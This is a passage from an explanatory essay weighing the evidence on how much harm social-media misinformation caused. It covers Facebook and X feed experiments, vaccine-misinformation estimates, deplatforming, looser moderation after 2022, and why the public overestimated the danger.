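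The deactivation experiment came closer to testing a world without Facebook's misinformation, although it also removed everything else on Facebook. Allcott and colleagues offered 27 per cent of the participants $150 to stay off for six weeks. They offered the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for one week, so both groups experienced leaving. About 15 to 20 per cent of the six-week group used the platform on a given day, while use in the control group returned to nearly 90 per cent.

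People who left Facebook knew less about recent news, by 0.098 standard deviations. They were also slightly better at telling true statements from misinformation, by 0.042 standard deviations. The second difference is about a fourteenth of the gap between people with and without a college degree, and it was not statistically significant after correction for testing many outcomes. On individual questions, leaving Facebook reduced belief in three false statements, including the claim that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots in the 2020 election, but did not change belief in any of the true ones. This fits the view that Facebook spreads some false beliefs, on a modest scale, along with a good deal of accurate news. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, in which leaving made people slightly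 happier and less informed.

Leaving Facebook lowered Trump's share of the two-party vote in the sample by an estimated 1.16 percentage points. Allcott and colleagues say an effect of this size would be meaningful in a close election, and Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by less than a point each. But the estimate fell just short of the threshold for statistical significance that they had set in advance. Leaving Facebook also barely changed how much people liked Trump. From that small change they would have expected a shift in votes less than a third as large as their estimate, so the true effect may well be smaller.

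Even if the estimate is right, it measures the effect of Facebook as a whole, including friends' opinions, campaign posts, advertising and accurate news. Advertising is unlikely to explain much of it. A Cato Institute research brief on a study by Allcott and others concluded that advertising on Facebook and Instagram had at most a minimal effect on political outcomes in 2020, and that an extra $1,000 of spending brought a party no more than 30 net votes. Nobody can tell from this experiment how much of the remainder came from false stories.

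The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and 19,857, about one in 530, ended up in the main sample. The researchers weighted the sample by party, race, education and activity to resemble Facebook's users, but people willing to leave Facebook for $150 may still differ from other users.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency settings

Facebook was changing its feed algorithm while the experiments ran. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the 2020 election to hold back false claims of voter fraud. The control group in the published study of the chronological feed was therefore using an algorithm that Facebook had altered to reduce untrustworthy news. The study did not report these changes.

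In the experiment, the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Some readers took this to mean that Facebook's algorithm does little to expose people to misinformation. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views in the ordinary feed fell by about 24 per cent after election day. If the emergency changes had lowered it by that much throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown only about 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The emergency period also overlapped only partly with the experiment, so the normal gap may have been wider.

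The original researchers can fairly point out that their paper acknowledged a different ranking system might have produced different results, but that caveat was general and did not mention that the system had changed partway through. The argument later widened to Meta's influence over such collaborations. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two of the academics involved, critics wrote that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. They also objected that others can't easily replicate findings based on a platform's own categories and data.

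The objection seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally reduces misinformation, but it weakens the findings on attitudes less. The emergency settings probably widened the difference in untrustworthy content between the two groups, and the researchers still found no difference in polarisation or political knowledge. But people with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook, so they may not have seen more untrustworthy posts in total. And if the emergency settings worked, part of the 2020 research took place when Facebook had less untrustworthy content than in most other months.

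### Turning an algorithm on

By 2020 many participants in the Meta experiments had used Facebook for years. If the algorithm had already changed their views, or the accounts they followed, turning it off for three months might not have undone the change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this possibility without the platform's cooperation. For seven weeks in summer 2023 they paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one. They randomly assigned the feeds among people who already used the algorithm and among people who didn't, so they could measure the effects of turning it on and off separately. The final sample was 4,965 people.

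Turning the algorithmic feed off had no measurable effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study, but turning it on changed some of them. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise the issues Republicans care about, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party allegiance and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

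Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It promoted conservative posts, and users began to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they turned it off. The Meta results are therefore hard to read as evidence that Facebook's algorithm had never influenced anybody.

The X experiment also has limits. Only about 1,200 participants began with the chronological feed, and they may not be typical, because they were not using X's default setting. X's algorithm in 2023 differed from Facebook's in 2020. The researchers studied political content in general, so the experiment provides little evidence about fabricated stories, but it does show that a few weeks of different content can move some opinions.

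Another independent team used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity up or down in people's X feeds, which changed how those people felt about the opposing party. An expert consulted by Science Media Centre Spain said the result directly challenged the Meta findings on the chronological feed. Such experiments are rare because researchers who want to test a platform's features generally need the company's help and seldom get it, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

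### Multiplying persuasion by exposure

None of these platform experiments isolates the effect of fake news. Allcott and Gentzkow tried to estimate it by arithmetic in 2017, and working backwards from the election result shows how persuasive each story would have had to be to change it. Clinton would have had to carry Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin to win, and Trump's widest margin in those states was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. If the average voter saw 1.14 fake stories and every one favoured Trump, each would have had to move the margin by about 0.68 points to account for his lead there. Allcott and Gentzkow's benchmark for a television advertisement is 0.02 points, so one fake story would have needed as much effect as about 34 advertisements. An early version of their paper put the number at 36.

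If the 0.02 points is a change in one candidate's share of the vote, not in the gap between the candidates, the number of advertisements falls by half. A story as persuasive as even 17 advertisements would still be remarkable, especially since many of its readers had already made up their minds. But the calculation uses advertisements as its benchmark, which are a different kind of message. A better estimate would measure how persuasive the stories themselves were.

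Allen, Watts and Rand estimated the impact of Covid-19 vaccine content on Facebook in a 2024 *Science* article. They defined the impact of a piece of content as its persuasive effect on each viewer multiplied by the number of people who saw it. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) describes the method. Experiments on 18,725 people measured how vaccine stories changed their intention to get vaccinated. The researchers used the results, along with crowdsourcing and machine learning, to predict the effects of 13,206 vaccine-related links, then combined the predictions with Facebook's data on exposure. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the feature that best predicted a harmful effect was how strongly a story implied that vaccines endanger health.

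The researchers separated links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation from unflagged links. Flagged stories were more persuasive per view, but few people saw them. Across the roughly 233 million Facebook users in the United States, flagged stories lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an average of 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

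Many of those unflagged stories were accurate. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a flagged post about microchips in the vaccine with a factual article about the rare case of a healthy young person who died after receiving it. One factual newspaper story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, drew nearly 55 million views on Facebook, about six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. MIT Sloan (2024) blamed misleading content from mainstream news sources.

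An average drop of 0.05 percentage points across 233 million people means that about 117,000 lost the intention to get vaccinated because of flagged stories. For unflagged stories, the figure is 5.3 million. Not everybody who changes an intention acts on it, and the researchers estimate that the unflagged stories prevented about three million vaccinations. At the same ratio, the flagged stories would have prevented about 66,000. In a pandemic that killed more than a million Americans, that is a real harm, but it can't explain why tens of millions of people went without the vaccine.

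These figures depend on several assumptions. People stated their intentions soon after reading, and some of the effect would have faded. The researchers also had to assume that the effects of different stories add up when one person sees several, which may overstate the total for people who saw many stories making the same point. The data covered only links, which would understate the effect, because false vaccine claims also spread in photographs, videos and comments. The 46-fold gap also depends on which stories fact-checkers reviewed, because any false story they missed counts as unflagged.

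Even with generous allowances for these problems, the vaccine estimates support researchers' claim that fabricated stories reach too few people to do most of the damage. They also suggest that what people read on Facebook influenced millions of health decisions. A single-exposure experiment with a few hundred people could not have detected effects of this size.

### The case for taking the effects seriously

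The psychologist Ullrich Ecker and six colleagues have made the strongest case against playing misinformation down, first in a 2024 comment in *Nature*, "Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think", and then at greater length in *American Psychologist* in 2025. They object to what they call a "minimizing position", above all the idea that governments and the public can safely ignore misinformation. They conclude that misinformation is common enough to matter under "reasonably inclusive definitions", and they write in the 2025 article that it "has causal impacts on important beliefs and behaviors".

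The claim that misinformation can change beliefs and behaviour is hard to dispute as worded. Flagged stories made some people less willing to get vaccinated, and climate misinformation led fewer people to sign a petition. The disagreement is about how large these effects are, and Ecker's group argues that the usual experiments are bound to underestimate them.

One of their reasons is that small effects accumulate, but whether they do depends on how fast each one fades. Suppose a person reads one false story a week, and each lowers their trust in vaccines by 0.1 points on a scale of 100. If the effects last, the loss after a year is 5.2 points. If half of the remaining effect wears off every week, the loss never exceeds 0.2 points. Nyhan and colleagues describe the effects of information on opinion as often small and temporary, and they found no sign that their results varied with the number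 of years people had used Facebook. The evidence from X suggests that effects can last, because the algorithm there changed whom people followed, and that change persisted. Accumulation seems most likely for people who have joined a group or subscribed to a channel and so keep receiving the same message.

Ecker's group also argues that rare acts of violence do not show up in averages, which is clearly right. About 2,000 people entered the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States around that time, so the whole crowd would amount to roughly one user in 115,000. An experiment with 20,000 people would probably not include any of them. The riot also shows how hard it is to assign blame. The rioters acted on a false claim about the election, but Trump had made that claim to them himself, and nobody knows how many would have come to Washington if it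 had never circulated on social media. Court records and interviews with the people involved are better evidence on that question than any survey average.

The ethical argument is that researchers cannot test the most harmful effects. For example, they can't show unvaccinated people false claims about vaccines for a year and count the deaths. Nyhan and colleagues say that ethical concerns led them to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, and they accept that an increase might do more harm than the same reduction does good. Researchers can partly get around the problem by using mild falsehoods and correcting them afterwards, which *Debriefing works* reports doing successfully, or by randomising people between two feeds that a platform already offers. These methods can't test the worst cases, but the missing evidence is no sign that the effects are large.

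Two of Ecker's co-authors, Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek, also worked on the American Psychological Association's consensus statement on health misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín et al., 2025) lists how much misinformation affects real-world behaviour as one of the significant remaining questions.

### Rare events, long periods and whole societies

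| Design | Rare events | Long periods | Whole societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing people false stories | Samples are far too small | Usually measures effects soon after reading | Leaves out how journalists, politicians and neighbours react |
| Changing feeds or removing accounts | Even 20,000 people are too few | Covers weeks or months, often after years of use | Changes the feeds of participants only |
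| Multiplying persuasion by exposure | Can turn a small average into a number of people, but cannot identify the few who turn violent | Depends on how long the researcher assumes an effect lasts | Covers every user, but usually ignores their influence on one another |
| Comparing places or periods | Can count riots, deaths or votes | Can cover years | Includes collective reactions, but other differences may explain the result |

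The column on whole societies matters most for the fear of 2016, which was about democracy rather than individual voters. Experiments can miss effects on a whole society because the control group lives in that society too. If false stories persuade some activists, the activists press a politician, and the politician repeats the claim on television, then the control group hears it as well. The experiment then compares two groups that have both heard the claim, so it underestimates the effect of the stories.

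Experiments on individuals can also overstate what removing Facebook would achieve. Allcott and colleagues point out that if everyone left at once, people might get their information differently and news outlets might cover different things. Some of Facebook's false stories would presumably reach the same readers by other routes.

Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing whole communities. *Debriefing works* notes that one team tried this with political misinformation and voting, but could measure the effects only by municipality. Municipal figures do not show who read the false stories or whether those readers changed their votes, and municipalities where many people read them may have voted differently anyway.

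## Was the harm never large, or was it prevented?

Much of the evidence that fake news had small effects comes from years when platforms were removing, labelling or demoting false stories, so the effects may have been small partly because alarm led platforms to act. A harm can turn out smaller than forecast for four reasons: it was never large, people prevented it, it occurred in a group, country or medium that few people were measuring, or it has not arrived yet. More than one can apply, since prevention may have reduced a danger that was modest to begin with.

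Successful prevention can make a danger look as if it had never been real, which is known as the preparedness paradox. A Slate article on the year 2000 computer problem quoted the complaint that people who avoid a problem then have no evidence of their success. The paradox is a good reason not to conclude too much when little harm occurs, but it can also be used to excuse a failed forecast. Anyone who says that prevention worked needs evidence from places or periods without it.

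| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was never large | Little harm in places or periods without protection | Serious harm wherever protection was missing |
| People prevented it | Harm had begun, or its cause was rising, and fell once protection started | Similar places without protection did just as well |
| It lay elsewhere | The same kind of harm turns up in another group, country or medium | Good measurements there find little |
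| It has not arrived yet | The cause is still building up, or the delay is known to be long | The expected date has passed and the trend is downward |

### Three older scares

The year 2000 problem came from programs that stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. The US Department of Commerce estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion dealing with it. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less to prepare than the United States or Britain, but also had only minor failures. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), took this as a sign that much of the spending had been unnecessary.

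The comparison with countries that prepared little is not quite fair, because they often relied less on old custom-built software and could install corrected versions of commercial programs that others had paid to fix. The fault did cause a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give more than 150 of them wrong risk estimates for Down's syndrome. A general breakdown was probably never likely, but the repairs must have prevented a good many failures like that one.

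In 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a new and fatal brain disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), from cattle with "mad cow disease". In 2002 Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that between 50 and 50,000 more people in Britain would die after eating infected beef. About 74 have died since then, bringing the total to 178. Those deaths are within the forecast range, though anyone who remembered only the 50,000 would think the forecast was badly wrong.

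Prevention can't explain why the number ended up near the bottom of the forecast range. The government had banned the riskiest parts of cattle from human food in 1989 and older cattle in 1996, so nearly all the infections the forecasters were trying to estimate had already happened, and there was no cure. Some estimates were high because the forecasters didn't know how easily people caught the disease or how long it took to appear.

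It took longer to judge whether many more people would die of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease. In 2013 a survey of about 32,000 stored appendices found signs of the abnormal protein linked to the disease in roughly one in 2,000, which would imply some 30,000 carriers in Britain. But deaths had peaked at 28 in 2000, and the last recorded death was in 2016. A large second wave now looks very unlikely, although kuru, a related disease, can take more than 50 years to appear.

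Ozone depletion is the clearest case of a real danger that people averted. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. British scientists reported in 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, and governments signed a treaty in 1987 to cut CFC production. Measurements from aircraft detected the chlorine compounds that the theory predicted, CFC levels fell after the controls, and the ozone layer has started to recover. In 2009, Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, and in their model two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The simulation is credible because researchers could check its chemistry against observed ozone losses.

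### Fake news before and after Facebook acted

The 2016 campaign is the closest thing to a period without protection against fake news. Facebook had done little about false stories by then. It began working with professional fact-checkers in December 2016, a month after the election, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking. Browsing logs and Twitter feeds from that autumn showed that average exposure was low and that a small minority saw most of the fake news. Moderation cannot explain those results, so they are the best evidence that the harm people feared in 2016 was never large.

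Low exposure in 2016 doesn't guarantee low exposure later, and a comparison of Facebook and Twitter suggests that Facebook's measures reduced the spread of fake news. In *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu followed 569 sites known for false stories. Interactions with these sites rose on both platforms until the end of 2016. They then kept rising on Twitter but fell by more than half on Facebook, which had started to demote stories that fact-checkers rated false. Interactions with other news sites followed similar trends on the two platforms, so a general loss of interest in news probably doesn't explain the fall on Facebook.

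The list of sites would have become outdated as owners moved to new addresses, but that should have lowered the Twitter figures too. A bigger weakness is that the study measured interactions rather than what people saw. Facebook also changed its feed in other ways in those years, so the researchers could not attribute the fall to any single measure.

Reducing exposure to fake news prevents harm only if that exposure was causing harm. AdNews' *Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026) describes an experiment, published in *Science Advances* in July 2026, in which researchers cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent for more than 15,000 users over three months. They found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarisation, even among the users who had seen the most misinformation beforehand, where an effect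 seemed most likely.

That experiment can't show what would have happened without any moderation, because the users had spent years on platforms that already moderated content, and their friends' feeds did not change. It suggests that few people would change their minds within months if a platform made its rules moderately tighter or looser.

### Removing accounts and closing a site

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation, as well as Trump's. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, studied the results with a panel of more than 500,000 American users. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, Twitter removed 1,361 members of the panel, about one in 440, who had posted 24 per cent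 of the misinformation the panel shared. Misinformation fell after the removals, partly because those people could no longer post. Their followers also shared less of it, and many heavy sharers whom Twitter had not removed left on their own.

McCabe and colleagues could not say how large the effect was, because the removals coincided with the riot and its aftermath. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, report that the sharing of misinformation dropped right after the 2016 election but stayed fairly high after the 2020 election until 6 January. Some of the drop after 6 January would probably have happened anyway, once Biden was in office and disputing the count no longer served a purpose. Miller and Hendrix also report that Twitter users shared misinformation at five times the 2016 rate during the 2020 campaign, so the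 low figures for 2016 may no longer have held there.

Twitter had less success with vaccines. It began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020, added a "five strikes" rule for repeat offenders in March 2021, and stopped enforcing the policy in November 2022. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed more than 400 million tweets from that period. The most prominent American vaccine sceptics produced a smaller share of the tweets than earlier trends predicted. But the share from vaccine-sceptical communities as a whole rose from about 25 per cent of the tweets in the sample to about 60 per cent, and their retweet rate rose from roughly one per 500 followers to one per 200.

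Those shares don't show that the removals backfired. The sample consists of tweets about vaccines, so if ordinary users lost interest after getting vaccinated, the sceptics' share would have grown even if they tweeted no more than before. The vaccine rollout also coincided with the new rules. But the figures are hard to reconcile with Twitter having suppressed vaccine scepticism, so its removals are a poor explanation for any absence of harm.

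The closure of Parler, a small social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right, was a cleaner test. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, and it stayed offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels that tracked people's browsing to compare 344 active Parler users with similar people who used other fringe sites. On mobile phones, Parler users' chance of visiting Parler on a given day fell by 17.6 percentage points, while their chance of visiting another fringe site such as Gab or Rumble rose by 15.9 points. The overall change in fringe activity was small and not statistically significant on either phones or computers.

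The researchers measured visits to fringe sites, not the false stories people saw there, and the weeks after the riot were unusual. Still, the result fits earlier evidence that the heaviest consumers of fake news go looking for it. Studies of other bans give mixed results. Communities that moved from Reddit to a similar site called Voat were generally less active there, according to *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*. But *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* cites a study in which people banned from Twitter and Reddit became more active on Gab and posted more toxic content.

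A ban's effect on harm probably depends on whose exposure it changes. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) examined 165 bans of 101 people and found that public attention to the influencers, measured by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, went down. Most of an influencer's audience won't follow them to an obscure site, but committed supporters may. Bans can therefore reduce ordinary users' exposure to fake news while having little effect on the small group who see most of it.

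Platforms also left most false content up. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025), a study of Twitter's moderation during the war in Ukraine, cites a finding that Facebook and Twitter removed only about 8 to 15 per cent of posts linking to Russian propaganda or untrustworthy sources. Without those removals, there would have been 9 to 18 per cent more such posts, which isn't enough to turn a small problem into a large one. This estimate leaves out demotion, which hides a post from most people without deleting it, and posts that users didn't write for fear of a ban. It would also understate the effect of removals if platforms mostly removed the posts that were spreading fastest.

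### After the platforms loosened their rules

If moderation had been holding back a large harm, that harm should appear when platforms moderate less. Two large platforms have done so. Soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, on 27 October 2022, the company restored Trump's account, dropped its policy on Covid-19 misinformation and disbanded its council of outside safety advisers, according to *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023). In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States.

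The best recent data from X show that what people saw changed, but not why. *Friends as Sensors* (Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues, 2026) compared tweets from randomly chosen users with tweets from the better-connected accounts those users retweeted. Between June and October 2024, views per post rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level when the well-connected accounts linked to right-leaning news outlets. Views of posts linking to left-leaning outlets stayed flat. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, scored the right-leaning outlets much lower, so people probably saw more unreliable news.

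The rise took place during a presidential campaign, and Angermaier and colleagues could not separate the effect of X's algorithm from the enthusiasm of its users or from paid promotion. Their data also cover only five months of 2024, so they can't show how X differs from Twitter before the sale. Only 0.81 per cent of the random users' tweets linked to a site with a NewsGuard rating, so the study leaves out nearly everything people post, including false claims in plain text, pictures and video.

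Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and other users vote on whether to show them. Meta says it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old programme. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0 per cent carried a note, compared with 20.5 per cent of such posts on X. Some posts without a note made false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Both findings can be true, because users may be correcting different posts, but the claims that fact-checkers choose to check now mostly go uncorrected on Instagram.

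Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 notes from the month before the November 2026 midterm elections. Roughly a quarter were about American politics. Some notes corrected politicians, whom Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag, but many others offered opinions or unnecessary context.

These figures measure corrections, not how much misinformation people saw. Notes can reduce likes and reposts of a misleading post, but the person who wrote it usually keeps their followers, according to *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025). *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable drop in misleading posts after a correction. Fewer corrections therefore don't necessarily mean many more false posts, and there was no sign that the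 old fact-checks had greatly changed what people believed.

Meta publishes estimates of how often people see several other kinds of harmful content. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States while most kinds of rule-breaking content remained about as rare as before, though violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. By the second quarter of 2026 that figure had reached 0.20–0.21 per cent, according to the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), in which Meta attributes the latest rise to real-world events. The highlights of these reports give no figure for misinformation, so they do not show whether its harm was prevented or was never large. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a campaign group's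 report that hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025, but hateful comments are a different problem from misinformation.

The most thorough recent measurements of misinformation come from Europe. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Researchers searched six platforms for posts on health, climate change, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine, and sampled them so that posts with more views were more likely to be chosen. Professional fact-checkers judged each post. The earlier figures come from Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*.

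| Platform | Spring 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | about 20% | 25.0% |
| Facebook | about 13% | 14.9% |
| YouTube | about 8% | 12.3% |
| X | about 11% | 10.6% |
| Instagram | about 8% | 7.7% |

These percentages are far higher than the American figures for 2016, but the two measure different things. The European figures are shares of posts on five contested topics, not of all the news people read or everything in their feeds. Half the search terms were phrases common in misleading posts, such as "climate scam", which would raise the percentages. The fact-checkers also counted any false or misleading claim that might cause public harm, including the claim that lemon detoxifies the body. Health made up 43 per cent of the misinformation they found.

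The change between the two dates gives little evidence about the effect of looser moderation. X had changed its rules more than two years before the first measurement, and its figure stayed level. Meta ended fact-checking in the United States but not in Europe. Meta (2026) said in its European report for the second half of 2025 that it was still evaluating whether the January changes should apply there, so dropping the fact-checkers can't have caused the small rise on Facebook. The largest increases were on TikTok and YouTube.

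The data are too limited to show whether moderation had been preventing a large harm. Researchers would need comparable American measurements from before and after January 2025, and for X from before and after October 2022, but platforms make these difficult to obtain. Science Feedback asked six platforms for a random sample of posts, and only LinkedIn supplied one. European law requires platforms to report their moderation decisions, but *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that X reports acting on content without delay while doing nearly all the work by hand, which is hard to believe.

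The end of the partnership may also make misinformation harder to count. In an industry survey cited by *Community Notes*, 30 per cent of fact-checking organisations expected to produce fewer fact-checks because of Meta's decision. Studies that rely on fact-checkers to identify false stories could then find fewer of them, even if more were circulating.

### Harm elsewhere and harm to come

J.M. Berger (2024), who studies extremism, argues that low exposure figures miss the main route by which online falsehoods do damage. Politicians and television presenters spend a lot of time on social media, and if one of them repeats a false claim from there on air, it may reach millions of people even if few saw the original post. Berger points to the return of measles and to an estimate that vaccine hesitancy may have killed about 232,000 Americans during the pandemic.

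The route is plausible, and studies that count visits to fake news sites would miss it. But the 232,000 deaths are a total for vaccine hesitancy from any cause, and Berger doesn't estimate how many began with something online. Allen, Watts and Rand found that unflagged stories, many from mainstream newspapers, did far more to discourage vaccination than the ones fact-checkers had flagged. Berger agrees that politicians and television were the biggest factor in the myth that the 2020 election was stolen. This is good evidence that much of the harm from misinformation came from sources other than the obscure websites people worried about after 2016.

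Budak and colleagues also expect harm outside the United States and Western Europe, where researchers have little data, and among the small minority who see the most false content.

The harm may still arrive. After the year 2000 passed quietly, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote that her worried friends thought people learn nothing about the next danger from getting through one safely. The same could be said of the elections since 2016, because platforms have since changed their rules and AI has made false content cheaper to produce. But a warning with no date can never be proved wrong. Forecasters of vCJD deaths could check their predictions against the yearly count, which fell. If looser moderation is allowing a large harm, the first sign should be rising exposure among ordinary Americans who don't seek out fake news, and researchers could look for it by repeating the browsing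 studies of 2016 and 2020.

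## What people and experts believed, and what the alarm did

The average American saw little fake news, but most Americans thought they saw a great deal. In February and March 2018, Gallup asked 1,440 adults what percentage of the news they saw on social media was misinformation. The average answer was 65 per cent, and half the respondents said 75 per cent or more (Gallup/Knight Foundation, *Americans' Views of Misinformation in the News and How to Counteract It*, 2018). The average answer for news on television, on the radio and in newspapers was 39 per cent.

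Researchers who counted links and articles from untrustworthy sites during the 2016 campaign put their share at 5 or 6 per cent. Gallup's figure is not quite comparable, because its report treats a story as misinformation if it is made up or "cannot be verified as accurate", which covers far more than a list of bad websites. But even Science Feedback's broad count of posts on contested topics in Europe reached no more than a quarter, on TikTok. The wider definition therefore explains only part of the gap.

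Some of the answers probably measure distrust of the media. Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the news media thought 53 per cent of the news on television, on the radio and in newspapers was misinformation, while those with a favourable opinion thought 23 per cent was. *The affinity between anti-establishment reality perceptions and estimated misinformation*, based on surveys in seven countries, similarly reports that people hostile to the establishment tended to give higher estimates.

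Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, cite international surveys in which people worried more about misinformation than about terrorism, racism or climate change. They also cite a cross-country comparison in which fear of misinformation was unrelated to how common it was or how free the press was, so public fear is a poor guide to where the problem is worst.

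### The World Economic Forum's ranking

The World Economic Forum ranks about 33 global risks every January. Misinformation and disinformation topped its ranking of risks over the next two years in the 2024 and 2025 reports. In the *Global Risks Report 2026*, they fell to second in that ranking, behind economic conflict between countries, but rose from fifth to fourth in the ten-year ranking.

The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) calls the people it surveys experts. They come from the Forum's own network in business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society, so few of them are likely to study misinformation. For the 2026 report, 1,105 people rated the severity of at least one risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) had 780 such respondents.

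The ranking is therefore an average of impressions. Respondents don't estimate how many people a risk will hurt or how sure they are, and the order doesn't show whether second place is far ahead of tenth. Asked in the same survey which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, only 7 per cent chose misinformation, which put it fifth. The Forum also reworded, merged and added risks between the 2024 and 2025 reports, so a move of one place means little.

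Specialists have disagreed even about what misinformation is. In 2023 Altay and others surveyed 150 academics who study it. Most defined it as false and misleading information, but they differed over whether intent mattered and what counted as misinformation. They most often named partisanship as the reason people believe and share it, and the change they most wanted in their field was more data from outside the United States.

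### Why people overestimated the danger

Altay and Acerbi tested several explanations in February 2022, in surveys of 300 people in Britain and 302 in the United States. Respondents rated how dangerous misinformation was and how well they, their friends and family, and people in general could spot it. They rated their own ability at about 5.1 out of 7 in both countries, and that of people in general at 3.5 in Britain and 3.3 in the United States.

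Psychologists call the belief that others are easier to influence than oneself the third-person effect. The wider the gap people saw between themselves and others, the more they tended to worry about fake news. The correlation was 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States, and nothing else the researchers measured predicted worry as well in both countries.

That correlation is modest, and the five factors in the study together explained about a tenth of the variation in worry. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since someone who has often read that misinformation is everywhere may conclude that other people are falling for it. Also, some people who think they are better than average at spotting misinformation are right about that.

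In a second pair of surveys, with 599 people, more worried respondents were also more willing to like and share alarming headlines about misinformation. That would help such headlines spread, although people share far fewer headlines than they say they would.

The data available to researchers may also have made the problem look bigger. Engagement counts were easier to get than exposure figures, and social media were easier to study than television. Altay and colleagues counted 1,658 scientific articles on social networks from 2017 onwards and only 329 on television news. Facebook gave selected research teams faulty data, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think that earlier work based on those data probably overstated how common false information was (*Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, 2024). This is good evidence that the research was skewed, but nobody has shown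 how much the skew added to public fear.

Journalists often reported totals or growth rates without the figures needed to put them in proportion. One article on the pandemic reported that traffic to untrustworthy websites had risen by 70 per cent in a year, compared with 47 per cent for trustworthy ones. Altay and colleagues point out that in March 2020 the untrustworthy sites received 30 million more views than a year earlier, while the trustworthy sites received 2 billion more.

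Newspapers also overstated the findings of a 2018 study in *Science*, which found that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people on Twitter. The study included only contested stories that fact-checkers had examined, which left out most ordinary news, but many reports concluded that lies in general travel faster than the truth.

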